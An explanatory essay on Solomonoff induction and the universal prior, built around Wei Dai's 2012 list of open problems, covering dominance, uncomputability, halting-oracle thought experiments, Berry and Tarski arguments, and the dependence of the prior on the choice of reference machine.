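# Wei Dai's open problems for Solomonoff induction and the universal prior

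## Solomonoff induction and the questions Wei Dai asked about it

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, is an idealised method for predicting how a sequence of observations will continue. It treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the data, gives shorter programs more weight at the outset, and then adjusts the weights by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. The rule doesn't specify the starting probabilities, a gap that Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, calls the problem of the priors. Solomonoff filled it with a single starting distribution, the universal prior, which he intended for any prediction problem.

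In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), Rathmanner and Hutter wrote that one could now argue that Solomonoff had solved the problem of formalising optimal inductive inference. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who wrote the Crypto++ cryptography library and proposed b-money, a forerunner of Bitcoin, posted *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* (2012) on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Dai thought the theory was clearly on the right track, but he listed things about it that he had failed to make sense of for several years. Most of them concern particular parts of the theory.

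### How the prediction works

The data come as a string of bits (0s and 1s). Rathmanner and Hutter show how to turn many other problems, such as predicting tomorrow's weather or the colour of the next raven, into predicting the next symbol in a sequence, though someone still has to choose the encoding.

The hypotheses are programs for one fixed universal Turing machine, a computer able to run any program, called the reference machine. It reads a program from left to right and writes output bits as it goes, and it can never erase them. A program fits the data so far if its output begins with those data, and the bits it writes next are its prediction.

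Each program gets a weight of 2^−n, where n is its length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. The programs form a prefix-free code, which means that no valid program is the beginning of another valid program. The strings 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on are an infinite code of this kind. Kraft's inequality guarantees that the weights in any prefix-free code add up to at most 1. If every string of bits counted as a program, the strings of each length would have a total weight of 1, and the sum over all lengths would be infinite. A program's weight is also the chance of producing exactly that program by tossing a fair coin for each bit.

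A toy machine with only three programs is enough to show the whole procedure.

| Program | Output | Weight at the start | Share after the data "01" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0000… | 1/2 | 0 |
| 10 | 0101… | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| 110 | 0110 0110… | 1/8 | 1/3 |

The data "01" rule out the first program, which would have printed "00". The other two fit, with weights of 1/4 and 1/8. Dividing each weight by their total, 3/8, gives shares of 2/3 and 1/3. Program 10 continues with a 0 and program 110 continues with a 1, so the next bit is 0 with probability 2/3. If that bit is 0, only program 10 remains.

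The real reference machine runs every program, but the arithmetic is the same. Write $\ell(p)$ for the length of program $p$. The universal prior gives a string $x$ the weight

$$M(x) = \sum_{p \,:\, \text{output of } p \text{ begins with } x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

and the probability that the next bit is 0 is the ratio $M(x0)/M(x)$. In the toy case that is 1/4 divided by 3/8. A string scores well if a short program prints it, and also if many programs do. Rathmanner and Hutter see two old maxims at work in this: Epicurus' advice to keep every theory that fits the facts, and Occam's preference for the simplest.

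In the toy machine, no program begins with 111, so one in eight runs of coin tosses produces nothing. A real machine also has programs that print a few bits and then run forever without printing another. The weights of $x0$ and $x1$ can therefore add up to less than the weight of $x$, which is why mathematicians call $M$ a semimeasure instead of a probability measure. Neth writes that one can either rescale the weights at every step or interpret the missing weight as the probability that the data stop.

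Many hypotheses are statistical, for instance that a coin lands heads 60% of the time. A program can express this too: its first part describes a random process, and the remaining bits serve as the coin tosses that drive the process. (A program then counts in the sum only up to the last bit that the machine has read when it finishes printing $x$.) Grouping programs by their first part turns the formula into a mixture,

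$$M(x) = \sum_i w_i\, \mu_i(x)$$

where $\mu_i(x)$ is the probability that hypothesis $i$ gives to data beginning with $x$, and $w_i$ is 2 to the minus the length of the description of that hypothesis. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, sets out a theorem that the two recipes, random programs and weighted mixtures, yield exactly the same class of priors.

### The guarantee

The case for the universal prior rests on a short calculation. No term in a sum of non-negative numbers can exceed the sum, so for every hypothesis $i$ and every string $x$

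$$M(x) \ge w_i\, \mu_i(x).$$

This property is dominance: $M$ never gives an outcome less than a fixed positive fraction of the probability that $\mu_i$ gives it.

To turn dominance into a statement about forecasting, score each forecaster by log loss. The penalty for each bit is minus the logarithm, to base 2, of the probability that the forecaster gave to the bit that came. A forecaster who was certain and right pays nothing, and one who said 50% pays one bit. Adding up penalties amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the total loss on $x$ is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to $x$ as a whole. Taking logarithms on both sides of the inequality gives

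$$-\log_2 M(x) \;\le\; -\log_2 \mu_i(x) + \log_2 \frac{1}{w_i}.$$

The mixture therefore never loses to a program of weight $2^{-100}$ by more than 100 bits in total, however long the sequence. Over a million observations, that averages at most a ten-thousandth of a bit each. The bound holds for any data, because the derivation uses no assumption about where the data come from.

The toy machine illustrates the bound. Suppose the data run 010101… forever. Program 10 predicts them perfectly, so its loss is zero. The mixture's loss is about 0.2 bits on the first symbol, 1.2 on the second, 0.6 on the third, and zero after that. The total is exactly 2 bits, the most the bound allows for a program with weight 1/4.

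This is a guarantee relative to other forecasters. A specialized forecaster can still beat the mixture on data that suits it. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives the example of a machine that always predicts 0, which beats the mixture on a string of zeros. And if every program forecasts the data badly, the mixture may do so too. A stronger guarantee holds when the data come from a computable process, meaning one whose probabilities some program can compute. Sterkenburg notes that the mixture's predictions then converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. The expected squared error, summed over all predictions, also stays below a constant multiple of the length of the shortest program for the process. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) starts from this classical result.

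### Why no computer can run it

Computing $M(x)$ exactly requires knowing which programs will ever print $x$. A program that has run for a billion steps without printing $x$ may still print it on the next step. A general method for deciding whether a program will ever print $x$ would also solve the halting problem, which is determining whether any given program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved that no program can do that.

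An argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1963 shows that no predictor a computer could run has the same guarantee. Suppose a program makes the forecasts. A second program can run the first, find a next bit to which the first gives a probability of at most one half, print that bit, and repeat. The forecaster then has a loss of at least one bit at every step, while the hypothesis that the second program is generating the data has no loss, so no constant can bound the gap between their total losses.

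A computer can, however, approximate $M(x)$ from below. It runs all programs in turns, a few steps at a time, and adds $2^{-\ell(p)}$ to a running total whenever a program prints $x$. The total never falls and it converges to $M(x)$, but no one can tell at any point how far it still has to go. Each prediction is a ratio of two such rising numbers, so its estimate can move either way. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, proved that no procedure approximates the predictions from below. The estimates do converge, but a later one may be further from the truth than an earlier one. Sterkenburg points out that a forecaster has to stop calculating at some moment and issue a prediction. If a computable rule determines when, then the forecaster as a whole is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it.

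How much accuracy an approximation loses depends on whether one averages over possible worlds or looks at a single one. Li and Teng consider a predictor whose expected log loss, on data drawn from the mixture itself, exceeds the ideal by at most some small amount $\eta$. Averaged over possible worlds according to their prior weights, its extra squared error is also only of the order of $\eta$. In a single world of weight $w$, though, the extra error can be of the order of $\eta/w$. To show this, they pick an opening stretch of data to which the mixture assigns very low probability, and have the predictor guess at random for a long time after it. This adds almost nothing to the average error, because the stretch almost never occurs, but in a world that does begin that way, the predictor does badly for that whole time. With $w = 2^{-100}$ and $\eta$ at a millionth of a bit, $\eta/w$ is about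 $10^{24}$. I think this result is fairly encouraging for anyone who hopes to rely on approximations in typical worlds, but discouraging for unusual ones.

### The 2012 post

Dai's short post of 6 June 2012 opens with two arguments that no formal rule can capture induction as people understand it. The first starts from Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently strong formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences. A prior built on such a language would give probability zero to an alien device that decides which of those sentences are true, but a person would give it some small chance. The second adapts Berry's paradox, which concerns phrases like "the smallest number not definable in under twenty words". For any prior, the phrase "the first object to which this prior gives less than such-and-such a tiny probability" briefly describes an object that the prior treats as extremely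 complex. In the comments, Dai said he expected any formalisation that people could come up with to have a similar problem, at least if it was of the kind his arguments covered.

Five questions follow.

- Is Solomonoff induction good enough anyway? Dai asks whether an AI built to approximate it would do as well as any other agent people might build, even if its beliefs were not ones they would call correct.
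- Is complexity objective? The length of a program depends on the choice of reference machine, and nobody seems able to define complexity without some such choice. Perhaps that makes simplicity subjective.
- Is the theory an ideal or an approximation? The universal prior, or some repaired version of it, might be the one true prior. Or it might merely work well enough as a stand-in for any rational agent.
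- How does it apply to inputs that are not symbols? The mathematics deals in strings, and human beings have experiences.
- What does it actually say? Dai wants to know its verdict on whether we live in a universe without a creator that runs on physics, and on the Simulation Argument, which concerns the chance that we live inside a computer simulation.

Dai had considered these problems before 2012. According to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, he launched a mailing list called everything-list in January 1998, and on 13 July 2005 he sent it a message titled *is induction unformalizable?*. The message describes aliens who sell boxes that solve the halting problem, and an AI that refuses to believe in the boxes however well they perform. Dai had earlier proposed a stronger prior based on set theory, but he pointed out in the same message that it gave no weight to a device that could decide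 every set-theoretic statement. The Tarski argument of 2012 is a tidier version of this objection. In 2005 he left open whether induction was impossible to formalise, whether the right formalism had not yet been found, or whether the intuition was wrong.

Dai first stated the Berry argument in its general form on another mailing list, in his message *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution* (2009), and the post repeats it almost word for word. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded LessWrong, replied that Solomonoff's distribution does not assume a computable universe. He said its purpose is to match any computable way of assigning probabilities to the universe, and cited the constant bound on log loss, which holds in every environment. Dai agreed that a computable human could not beat the distribution at that game, then spent much of the next two weeks looking for other games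 in which one could.

The post drew about a hundred comments, and Dai still lists Solomonoff induction as an open problem. It appears, with a link to the 2012 post, in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, which he published on 9 November 2025. The piece lists mostly philosophical problems that he had tried over the years to make clear to people working on AI risk.

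## Can a formal prior allow for worlds that no program could produce?

In Dai's story from 2005, aliens contact Earth and report that some fundamental laws of physics are not computable. They sell sealed boxes that they describe as halting oracles, which take one program an hour and output whether it will ever stop. Earth gets a free sample. Scientists test it in every way they can think of and find no mistake, and people prepare to spend their savings on more. But the AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud reasons with the universal prior, and it forbids the sale. All its hypotheses are programs, and no program can do what the box supposedly does. So it assigns the aliens' claim probability zero and attributes the sample's record to chance. Dai concluded that people don't reason this way, since enough evidence could persuade us that something uncomputable exists.

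One repair is to give the reference machine a halting oracle, which makes the aliens' boxes an ordinary hypothesis with positive weight. But machines with this oracle have their own halting problem, which none of them can solve, so the new prior would give probability zero to aliens selling boxes that solve it. Adding an oracle for each new halting problem produces the levels of the arithmetical hierarchy, and a prior built on any level excludes worlds that require a higher level.

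Dai had earlier tried to bypass the whole hierarchy with a set-theoretic prior. It measures an object's complexity by the length of its shortest description in the language of set theory, and a description of $l$ symbols from an alphabet of $n$ adds $n^{-l}$ to the object's weight. The description doesn't have to say how to calculate the object. "The correct answers to the halting problem" is enough, so the boxes, including those for higher levels, get positive weight.

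The drawback is that some of the weights may be unknowable. In the comments on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, a reader asked about the description "0 if the continuum hypothesis is true, otherwise 1". The continuum hypothesis is a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms neither prove nor refute. Dai answered that the description should count towards 0 if the hypothesis is true and towards 1 if it is false, although nobody knows how to find out which. The prior also still leaves out the device that decides every set-theoretic statement, a gap that Dai noticed.

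### The device that knows every truth

Tarski's theorem explains this gap. Suppose a formal language had a formula meaning "sentence number $k$ is true" that worked for all its own sentences. Sentences can be made to refer to themselves by number, so one could write a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is not true". That sentence would be true if false and false if true, so the language can't have such a formula. Now suppose a device shows a green light for every true sentence of the language and a red one for every false sentence. A description of the device in the same language would supply the missing formula, namely "the light is green for sentence $k$". The language therefore can't describe the device, and a prior that gives weight only to what the language can describe must give the device zero. A richer language can describe this device, but not the corresponding device for its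 own sentences.

In the first of several replies in the comments, Yudkowsky suggested that the set-up was at fault. A device inside the universe that answers every question about the universe must also answer questions about itself. If it is asked whether it will answer "no" to this very question, both answers are wrong, so no such device can exist and zero is the right probability. Dai responded that his device only decides the truths of one particular logic. A universe that contains the device can only be described in a richer language, so the trick question isn't among those the device has to answer.

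Yudkowsky then tried to describe a near-equivalent of Dai's device inside the logic. His substitute used a set theory with finitely many axioms and printed "true" for any sentence that holds in every set, with each set treated as a small mathematical universe. Dai proposed "these axioms are false" as a sentence on which the two devices would differ. He argued that if the axioms describe the universe of all sets, which is too big to be a set, then they fail inside each individual set, so the substitute prints "true" while his own device prints "false". Yudkowsky objected that some sets are large enough to satisfy the usual axioms. Both men said they were beyond their expertise, and the exchange ended without agreement.

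In the comments, Yudkowsky doubted that induction is to blame, since the truth predicate for any collection of formal languages taken together belongs to none of them. Dai agreed that Tarski's result causes trouble well beyond Solomonoff induction. He wanted either a method that gives such devices some positive probability for *every* formal language or a reasonable principle for ruling them out. Yudkowsky's remark makes the first look hopeless, since it's doubtful that any single formal method can cover every formal language. One could rule the devices out by assuming that nature is computable, as some commenters were happy to do. Sterkenburg calls that stance hard to evaluate and repeats a quip by the statistician Mark Schervish that nature, as far as he knows, doesn't share the computational limits of statisticians.

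### Berry's paradox as a recipe against any prior

Dai's other argument doesn't depend on a particular language. It uses Knuth's up-arrow notation for very large numbers, in which $3\uparrow\uparrow 3$ is $3^{27}$, or about 7.6 trillion, and $3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow 3$ is a tower of powers containing 7.6 trillion threes. For any probability distribution $P$ over the whole numbers, the probabilities add up to 1, so they must eventually fall below any positive limit. There is therefore a smallest number $x$ with $P(x) < 1/(3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow 3)$. This is a short description of $x$. If things with short descriptions should have a reasonable prior probability, then $x$ should have a far higher probability than $P$ gives it, whatever $P$ is.

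Several commenters on the 2012 post objected that the description includes $P$, so $x$ is only as simple as $P$. This is correct, but it helps only a distribution whose definition has more bits than anyone could write down, because only then would a weight of 2 to the minus the description's length be as low as $P(x)$. The universal prior can be defined in a few lines.

A better objection is that the clause isn't a program. Nobody can compute the universal prior exactly, so the clause gives no way to compute $x$, and Solomonoff induction wouldn't count it as a description. Dai accepted this but replied that a correct version of Occam's razor should count the clause anyway, because we can't rule out uncomputable physics that would let someone build a device that finds $x$ and gives it to us. Another commenter thought the argument instead supported giving $x$ a tiny probability despite its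 short description. The Berry argument now rests on the same intuition as the alien boxes, and it won't persuade anyone who doesn't share that intuition.

The 2009 exchange contains a version that needs less. Abram Demski, whose blog post on uncomputable universes had prompted Dai's message, first suspected that $x$ was ill-defined because its definition refers to all levels of Tarski's hierarchy of languages at once. Dai answered that for any particular $P$ it sits at most one level above $P$. A problem might arise for someone who speaks of all well-defined distributions together, but that still leaves an easy way to shoot down each candidate as it comes along. Demski then asked whether the paradox really needs the assumption that description length fixes probability, or whether dominance would be enough. It is. Given $P$, Dai defined a rival

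$$P'(x) = \begin{cases} 3^{-n} & \text{if } x \text{ is the least object with } P(x) < 1/(3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow n) \\ c\,P(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and chose $c$ so that the total is 1. For $n = 2$, the chosen object has a probability of less than one in 7.6 trillion under $P$ and of 1/9 under $P'$. As $n$ grows, the ratio of the two falls towards zero, so no fixed fraction will do and $P$ doesn't dominate $P'$. If $P$ is definable at one level of the hierarchy, $P'$ is definable at most one level higher. So no definable distribution dominates all definable distributions.

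Demski expected that any real solution to the standard paradoxes of truth would also apply to this one. He also thought a solution might leave the paradox in place and explain well why that is acceptable.

### Putnam's proof at every level

Dai's rival may have to belong to a higher level than the forecaster it defeats. Putnam's does not, because the sequence that always continues with the bit the forecaster considers less likely is computable whenever the forecaster is. Putnam directed the argument at Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a logic of induction. He required a universal method to eventually detect every computable pattern and to be computable itself, and showed that no method can do both.

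Sterkenburg presents Solomonoff's theory, in the rigorous form that Leonid Levin gave it around 1970, as an attempt to escape this proof. The same escape works for ordinary functions. Suppose a program could list all the programs $f_1, f_2, \dots$ that return a number for every input. Then $g(n) = f_n(n) + 1$ would be computable but differ from everything on the list, so no program can produce such a list. If programs are allowed to run forever without an answer, listing them all is easy, and $g$ leads to no contradiction because $f_n(n)$ may not exist. In the same way, the class of weightings that a computer can approximate from below has a member, the universal prior $M$, that dominates the whole class.

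The escape covers only the weights, not the predictions, which cannot be approximated from below. Sterkenburg gives a short proof by contradiction. Suppose the predictions could be approximated this way. We feed the predictor 1s until its estimated probability of another 1 exceeds one half. This must happen eventually, because the predictor learns every computable sequence, including an endless run of 1s. An estimate from below never falls, so the actual probability also exceeds one half. We then feed it a 0 and repeat the process. The resulting sequence is computable, but it contains infinitely many 0s and the predictor gives each of them a probability below one half. The predictor therefore fails to learn a computable sequence, which is a contradiction.

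One could weaken the requirement further and admit every predictor whose estimates eventually converge. A halting oracle makes it possible to compute what they converge to, so Putnam's original construction works again. Sterkenburg notes that these two proofs, given stronger and stronger oracles, rule out a universal predictor at every level of the arithmetical hierarchy. Dai argued in 2005 that moving up a level never brings in all the hypotheses. These proofs show that it also never yields a predictor that is best in its own class.

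### Is it good enough anyway?

Sterkenburg separates two possible meanings of "universal". A reliable predictor converges to the truth in any computable world. An optimal predictor does about as well in any world as any forecaster that people could build, so optimality requires an assumption only about which forecasters people can build.

Yudkowsky's 2009 defence was of the second kind and rested on the log-loss bound. The bound applies even to people who believe in uncomputable physics, because the brains they calculate with are still computable. Demski pointed out that the bound doesn't single out Solomonoff's distribution, since other uncomputable distributions dominate it and have the same guarantee.

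On 10 June Dai proposed a game with a different scoring rule, in which each player guesses the next bit and scores a point for every correct guess. A being with a hypercomputer (a machine that can do what no program can) works out what the Solomonoff predictor will guess and always sends the opposite bit, so the predictor never scores. The predictor's human-level opponent guesses 0 every time and scores whenever the predictor guesses 1. This happens infinitely often, because if the predictor ever settled on 0 for good, every later bit would be 1 and it would learn to guess 1. The opponent's lead therefore grows without limit.

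Yudkowsky replied that the predictor would give probabilities closer and closer to 50%, so its log loss would exceed that of a fair coin by only a finite amount. The arithmetic bears him out. Let the probability it gives to the bit that actually comes in round $t$ be $\tfrac12 - \varepsilon_t$. The coin's loss is exactly one bit per round, and the predictor's is at least $1 + 2\varepsilon_t/\ln 2$. If the coin hypothesis has weight $w$, the bound gives

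$$\sum_t \varepsilon_t \;\le\; \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,\log_2\frac{1}{w}.$$

With $w = 2^{-10}$, all the errors $\varepsilon_t$ over an infinite game add up to less than 3.5. But the size of an error doesn't matter in a point-scoring game. Giving the wrong bit a probability of 50.0001% loses as many points as giving it 99%, so a predictor can be wrong in every round and still have almost perfect log loss.

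People disagree about whether that counts against the universal prior. In *does solomonoff always win*, a 2011 LessWrong discussion, one participant asked why success at log loss should count for the prior if failure at guessing doesn't count against it. Another answered that the guessing game defeats every competing method too. The follow-up, *A math problem I’m trying to figure out now*, confirms that a suitable sequence can make any deterministic guesser wrong every time. It reports that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, suggested giving every strategy a weight, raising the weights of those that do well, and guessing at random with odds set by the weights. He thought this would do at most a constant worse than any human on average. That seems too optimistic, because in a long series of fair coin tosses, either "always 0" or "always 1" typically beats any guesser by roughly the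 square root of the number of rounds. The shortfall per round would still vanish, which may be enough. But the post also notes that a computer can't approximate this mixture from below, as it can Solomonoff's.

### The busy-beaver bet

Yudkowsky asked for a more natural example, without an adversary cleverer than the predictor. Dai answered with the busy-beaver numbers. BB($n$) is the largest number of steps that any halting Turing machine with $n$ states takes before it stops. BB(4) is 107 and BB(5) is 47,176,870, and the sequence eventually outgrows any sequence a program can compute.

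The data consist of BB(1) ones and a zero, then BB(2) ones and a zero, then BB(4) ones and a zero, and so on. In each round the player bets on 0 or 1. A bet on 0 pays 1 if the next bit is 0 and nothing otherwise. A bet on 1 pays $2^{-100}$ whatever the next bit is. A human who knows how the sequence works will bet on 1 every time after the first few rounds, because after the block of BB$(2^n)$ ones, betting on 0 until the next zero earns a single unit, while betting on 1 over the same period earns BB$(2^{n+1})/2^{100}$, which is vastly more.

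An agent using the universal prior bets on 0 whenever it gives 0 a probability above $2^{-100}$. Dai says this happens in every round whose position is easy to describe in terms of the earlier runs, such as twice the length of the last run, or three times its square plus four. The next busy-beaver number is never that easy to describe once the numbers are large, so the agent loses $2^{-100}$ on each of these bets. It makes a few more of them in every run, so the gap between it and the human grows without limit.

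This too is compatible with the log-loss bound, because the human never has to state a probability. To bet on 1, it's enough to know that the probability of a 0 is below $2^{-100}$. If the human had to state a probability for 0, a fixed $2^{-101}$ would add a tiny loss in each round, and the total over BB(8) rounds would be astronomical. A probability that shrinks during the run, say $1/t^2$ in its $t$-th round, would avoid that but lose about $2\log_2$ BB(8) bits when the zero finally comes. The universal prior does much better than either. One of its hypotheses is a program containing the machine that sets the record, which takes only on the order of $n \log n$ bits to write down for $n$ states, and that program predicts exactly when the zero comes. The misplaced bets on simple round numbers are a small drawback of including such hypotheses.

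Dai described the human as holding an uncomputable belief and reasoning about it by proof. Someone can prove that one option has a higher expected payoff than another without being able to calculate either payoff. Yudkowsky wondered whether such beliefs would have to be inconsistent, and Demski suggested calling them incompletely specified.

Dai's example treats each run as if the agent had not learned from earlier ones, but by then the agent has seen many runs that did not end at twice the length of the one before. Hypotheses in which runs don't end there will have gained weight, so it isn't obvious that the bad bets continue forever, and Dai gave no proof that they do. He did anticipate the complaint that they become extremely rare, and offered a slower sequence in response, in which each term is the smallest number that takes more than 100 bits to describe given the earlier terms. This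 uses Berry's phrase again, and defining a sequence by what the predictor finds hard to describe partly brings back the adversary that Yudkowsky wanted to exclude. The thread ends a week later without a reply from Yudkowsky to either version.

### Using an oracle without believing in one

The AI in the alien story makes a mistake that a real Solomonoff predictor wouldn't make. Suppose scientists ask the sample box about a fixed list of a million programs, which takes about 114 years at one query an hour. A hypothesis can reproduce all the answers from two numbers of about 20 bits each, the length of the list and the number of programs on it that stop. It runs all the programs side by side until the second number is reached, and the rest never stop. So some program a few dozen bits longer than a fixed overhead prints the entire record, and the predictor's total loss on the million answers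 is at most the length of that program. Random guessing would lose a million bits. A longer list needs new numbers, and no single program gets the whole infinite series right, so the claim that the box is a perfect oracle still has probability zero.

A comment on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* describes a computable strategy by which a predictor could also use the answers. The strategy is to ask the aliens which programs stop, expect those they call endless to keep running at every step, and keep a fallback in case the aliens are lying. This strategy is a program, so it is among the hypotheses, and a finite amount of evidence brings the predictor's forecasts close to the strategy's. The prior can do slightly more than this example suggests, because a hypothesis can also run the tested program itself and predict the result of any finite test.

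A clearer case has two boxes that both print the binary digits of Chaitin's Ω, the probability that a program chosen by coin tosses stops. No program can predict these digits better than chance in the long run, so the first box remains unpredictable, but the predictor soon learns that the second box repeats the first. It can learn this without any hypothesis that involves halting or oracles.

This also answers Dai's 2009 question of whether people who added a hypercomputer to their brains might outperform the predictor. If the predictor also receives the hypercomputer's outputs, its hypotheses can use them in the same way, and the log-loss bound still holds. If the outputs stay hidden inside the augmented brain, the predictor is being compared with an uncomputable forecaster, and the bound does not apply.

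The universal prior cannot assign a positive probability to the box being right about every program, including those that no one will ever see stop. This makes no difference to forecasting observations, because no finite set of observations could establish whether the box is always right. It could matter to someone who cares whether a program really runs forever and would pay the aliens to find out.

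## The choice of machine, and what the prior's probabilities mean

Dai asks whether complexity is objective, because every program's weight depends on the reference machine. He found it confusing that a formal version of Occam's razor has this free parameter. One commenter on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* thought every language has a bias: Turing machines favour worlds made of discrete cells, English favours explanations that involve minds, and some other language would make continuous fields simple.

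### The invariance theorem

The usual reply is that the choice matters only up to a constant. Write $K_U(x)$ for the Kolmogorov complexity of $x$ on machine $U$, which is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ there. Suppose an interpreter of $c$ bits lets $U$ run programs written for another machine $V$. Putting the interpreter in front of $V$'s shortest program for $x$ gives a program for $U$, so

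$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c.$$

This is the invariance theorem. The same step works for every program that contributes to the universal prior, so $M_U(x) \ge 2^{-c} M_V(x)$. A $c'$-bit interpreter for $U$ that runs on $V$ gives the reverse bound. The probabilities that the two priors assign to a string therefore differ by a factor of at most about $2^c$ in one direction and $2^{c'}$ in the other.

For prediction, this guarantees that a forecaster using $U$ loses at most $c$ bits more than one using $V$, however long the data sequence is.

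But the theorem doesn't limit the size of $c$. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, gives the example of a string of a million coin tosses. An ordinary machine almost certainly has no short program for it, so its probability there is about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. Another machine could print this string when its input is 0, and run the ordinary machine on the rest of the input when the first bit is 1. This machine can still run every program, but the string's probability on it exceeds 1/2. Sterkenburg notes that the difference in complexity per symbol between two machines vanishes as data accumulates if someone fixes the machines first, but can be anything if they pick the machines after fixing the data.

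Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, gives the example of a friend who assigns a 50% chance to Bigfoot standing in the next room. On some convoluted machine, "the laws of physics plus Bigfoot next door right now" is a very short program, because the machine's language has Bigfoot built in. Suppose the Bigfoot clause adds 200 bits to a program for physics on an ordinary machine and nothing on the convoluted one. The odds that Bigfoot is there are then $2^{-200}$ to 1 on the ordinary machine and even on the convoluted one. The empty rooms the friend has seen don't change these odds, because the programs with and without the clause both reproduce them. Opening the door would settle the question, and the friend's prediction would incur a log loss of only one bit, but that doesn't help someone who has to decide whether to open it.

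A commenter on Matolcsi's post suggested looking at how the friend formed the belief. Perhaps the friend says "50–50" about anything that either happens or doesn't. This is a sensible way to assess a friend, but it relies on experience of which habits of thought lead to true beliefs, so it already assumes a reasonable prior.

### Attempts to remove the choice

In the 2012 comments, a commenter proposed measuring the distance between programming languages by the length of the interpreters between them, and using the distances to find a less arbitrary starting point. Someone replied that this was like finding the stationary distribution of a Markov chain (the long-run share of time a random walk spends in each place), but left open whether one exists, a question Müller had already answered.

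He proposed that unnatural computers should be hard to imitate. In his example, the rigged machine needs one extra bit to imitate the ordinary one, but the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate the rigged one. A computer that has read some of its input behaves from then on like another computer, so random input bits produce a random walk from computer to computer. Müller restricted the walk to universal computers. If the walk spent a stable share of its time at each one, those shares could serve as weights, and averaging over all the machines would give a prior that favours none of them.

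No such stable shares exist. Müller constructed an endless chain of universal computers in which the $i$-th reads $i$ random bits. If the bits are all zeros, it turns into an ordinary computer, and otherwise it turns into the next computer in the chain. The chance of leaving the chain at step $i$ is $2^{-i}$, which shrinks fast enough that a walk starting at the first computer has about a 29% chance of never leaving. Some smaller collections of computers have a stationary distribution, but using one requires choosing the collection.

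Müller also gave a more general argument. If every computer's output strings are renamed in the same computable way, the network of computers imitating one another keeps the same structure, so a string and its new name must have equal probability. Different renamings can turn any string into infinitely many others, and infinitely many equal probabilities can't have a finite sum unless they are all zero. In physics, renaming corresponds to a change of format, such as listing the velocities of gas particles before their positions. Müller concluded that every attempt to remove the dependence on a machine must fail. The argument does rule out any method that treats all formats alike. Someone might still have a good reason to prefer one format, but a reason drawn from knowledge of our world would be evidence, which the prior is supposed to precede.

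A more modest proposal is to accept a machine only if it and an ordinary machine can each simulate the other with a short interpreter. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) objects that this only moves the choice to which machine counts as ordinary. The proposal also fails to exclude some very bad machines, as Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) for AIXI, an idealised agent that takes the actions with the highest expected reward under the universal prior.

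Their construction starts with any computable policy, such as always doing nothing. They add a hypothesis under which the world behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives it zero reward forever after the first deviation. They give this hypothesis a weight of 1/2 and the original prior a weight of $\varepsilon/2$. While the agent follows the policy, the two make identical predictions, so their relative weights never change. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, deviating has an expected reward of at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$. The agent therefore follows the policy as long as it expects the policy to yield more than $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 1/1000$, the rigged machine needs at most 10 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. The interpreter that runs the rigged machine's programs on the ordinary machine has to describe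 the policy, but it is also short if the policy is simple.

A predictor would not get stuck like this, because it sees the next bit whatever it forecasts. AIXI could test the threat only by disobeying. Leike and Hutter consider an agent that earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly. A rigged prior can keep it on a policy that gets one bit in three right, although guessing at random would get half. This works only if the agent cares about rewards beyond the next one. More generally, they prove that no invariance theorem can hold for AIXI. Dai asks whether an AI approximating Solomonoff induction would do as well as any other. For an AI that acts, the answer therefore depends on the machine. Forcing the agent to explore helps, and one such agent approaches the best achievable reward on average whatever the machine. But it has to take actions it believes are very likely to be damaging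 or dangerous.

Someone interested only in prediction can still appeal to convergence. When a computable process generates the data, the predictions from every reference machine converge to the true probabilities, and therefore to each other. Sterkenburg notes that for any two machines there are sequences on which the predictions never converge to each other, but these almost never occur under a computable process.

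Computable approximations lose this guarantee. Let $D$ be the sequence that Putnam's argument constructs against one computable forecaster. A second computable forecaster can include $D$ among its hypotheses. If the data follow $D$, the second becomes nearly certain of each next bit, while the first never gives the correct bit a probability above one half, so their forecasts never converge. As Sterkenburg recounts, Neth turned this into a dilemma for defenders of Solomonoff induction. They answer the complaint about the choice of machine by appealing to convergence, and the complaint about uncomputability by appealing to approximations, but they can't give both answers at once. They could reply that the approximation only estimates a reasoner's real, uncomputable probabilities, but if a physical reasoner gets every forecast from the approximation, it's hard to see what would make the uncomputable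 probabilities its real ones.

### Is it simplicity that does the work?

The choice of machine matters because it defines simplicity, but Sterkenburg argues that very little of the theory depends on simplicity. The standard weights are the probabilities of producing each program by tossing a fair coin, but the coin could be biased. If it comes up 0 nine times in ten, a program consisting of twenty 0s has a weight of about 0.12, while the two-bit program 11 has a weight of 0.01. Sterkenburg cites a theorem that biased coins, and many other random sources, yield exactly the same class of priors as fair coins when every suitable universal machine is allowed.

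All these priors converge to the truth on data from any computable process. The proof uses only dominance, which requires each hypothesis to have some positive weight but doesn't require simpler ones to have more. Sterkenburg concludes that it's unclear what Occam's razor adds to the explanation of why the predictions are good.

Some preference for short programs is unavoidable. At most a hundred hypotheses can each have a weight of 1% or more, so beyond a certain length every program must have less than 1%. But this limit still allows the first trillion programs to get more likely as they get longer, so it doesn't support the particular rule that each extra bit halves the weight.

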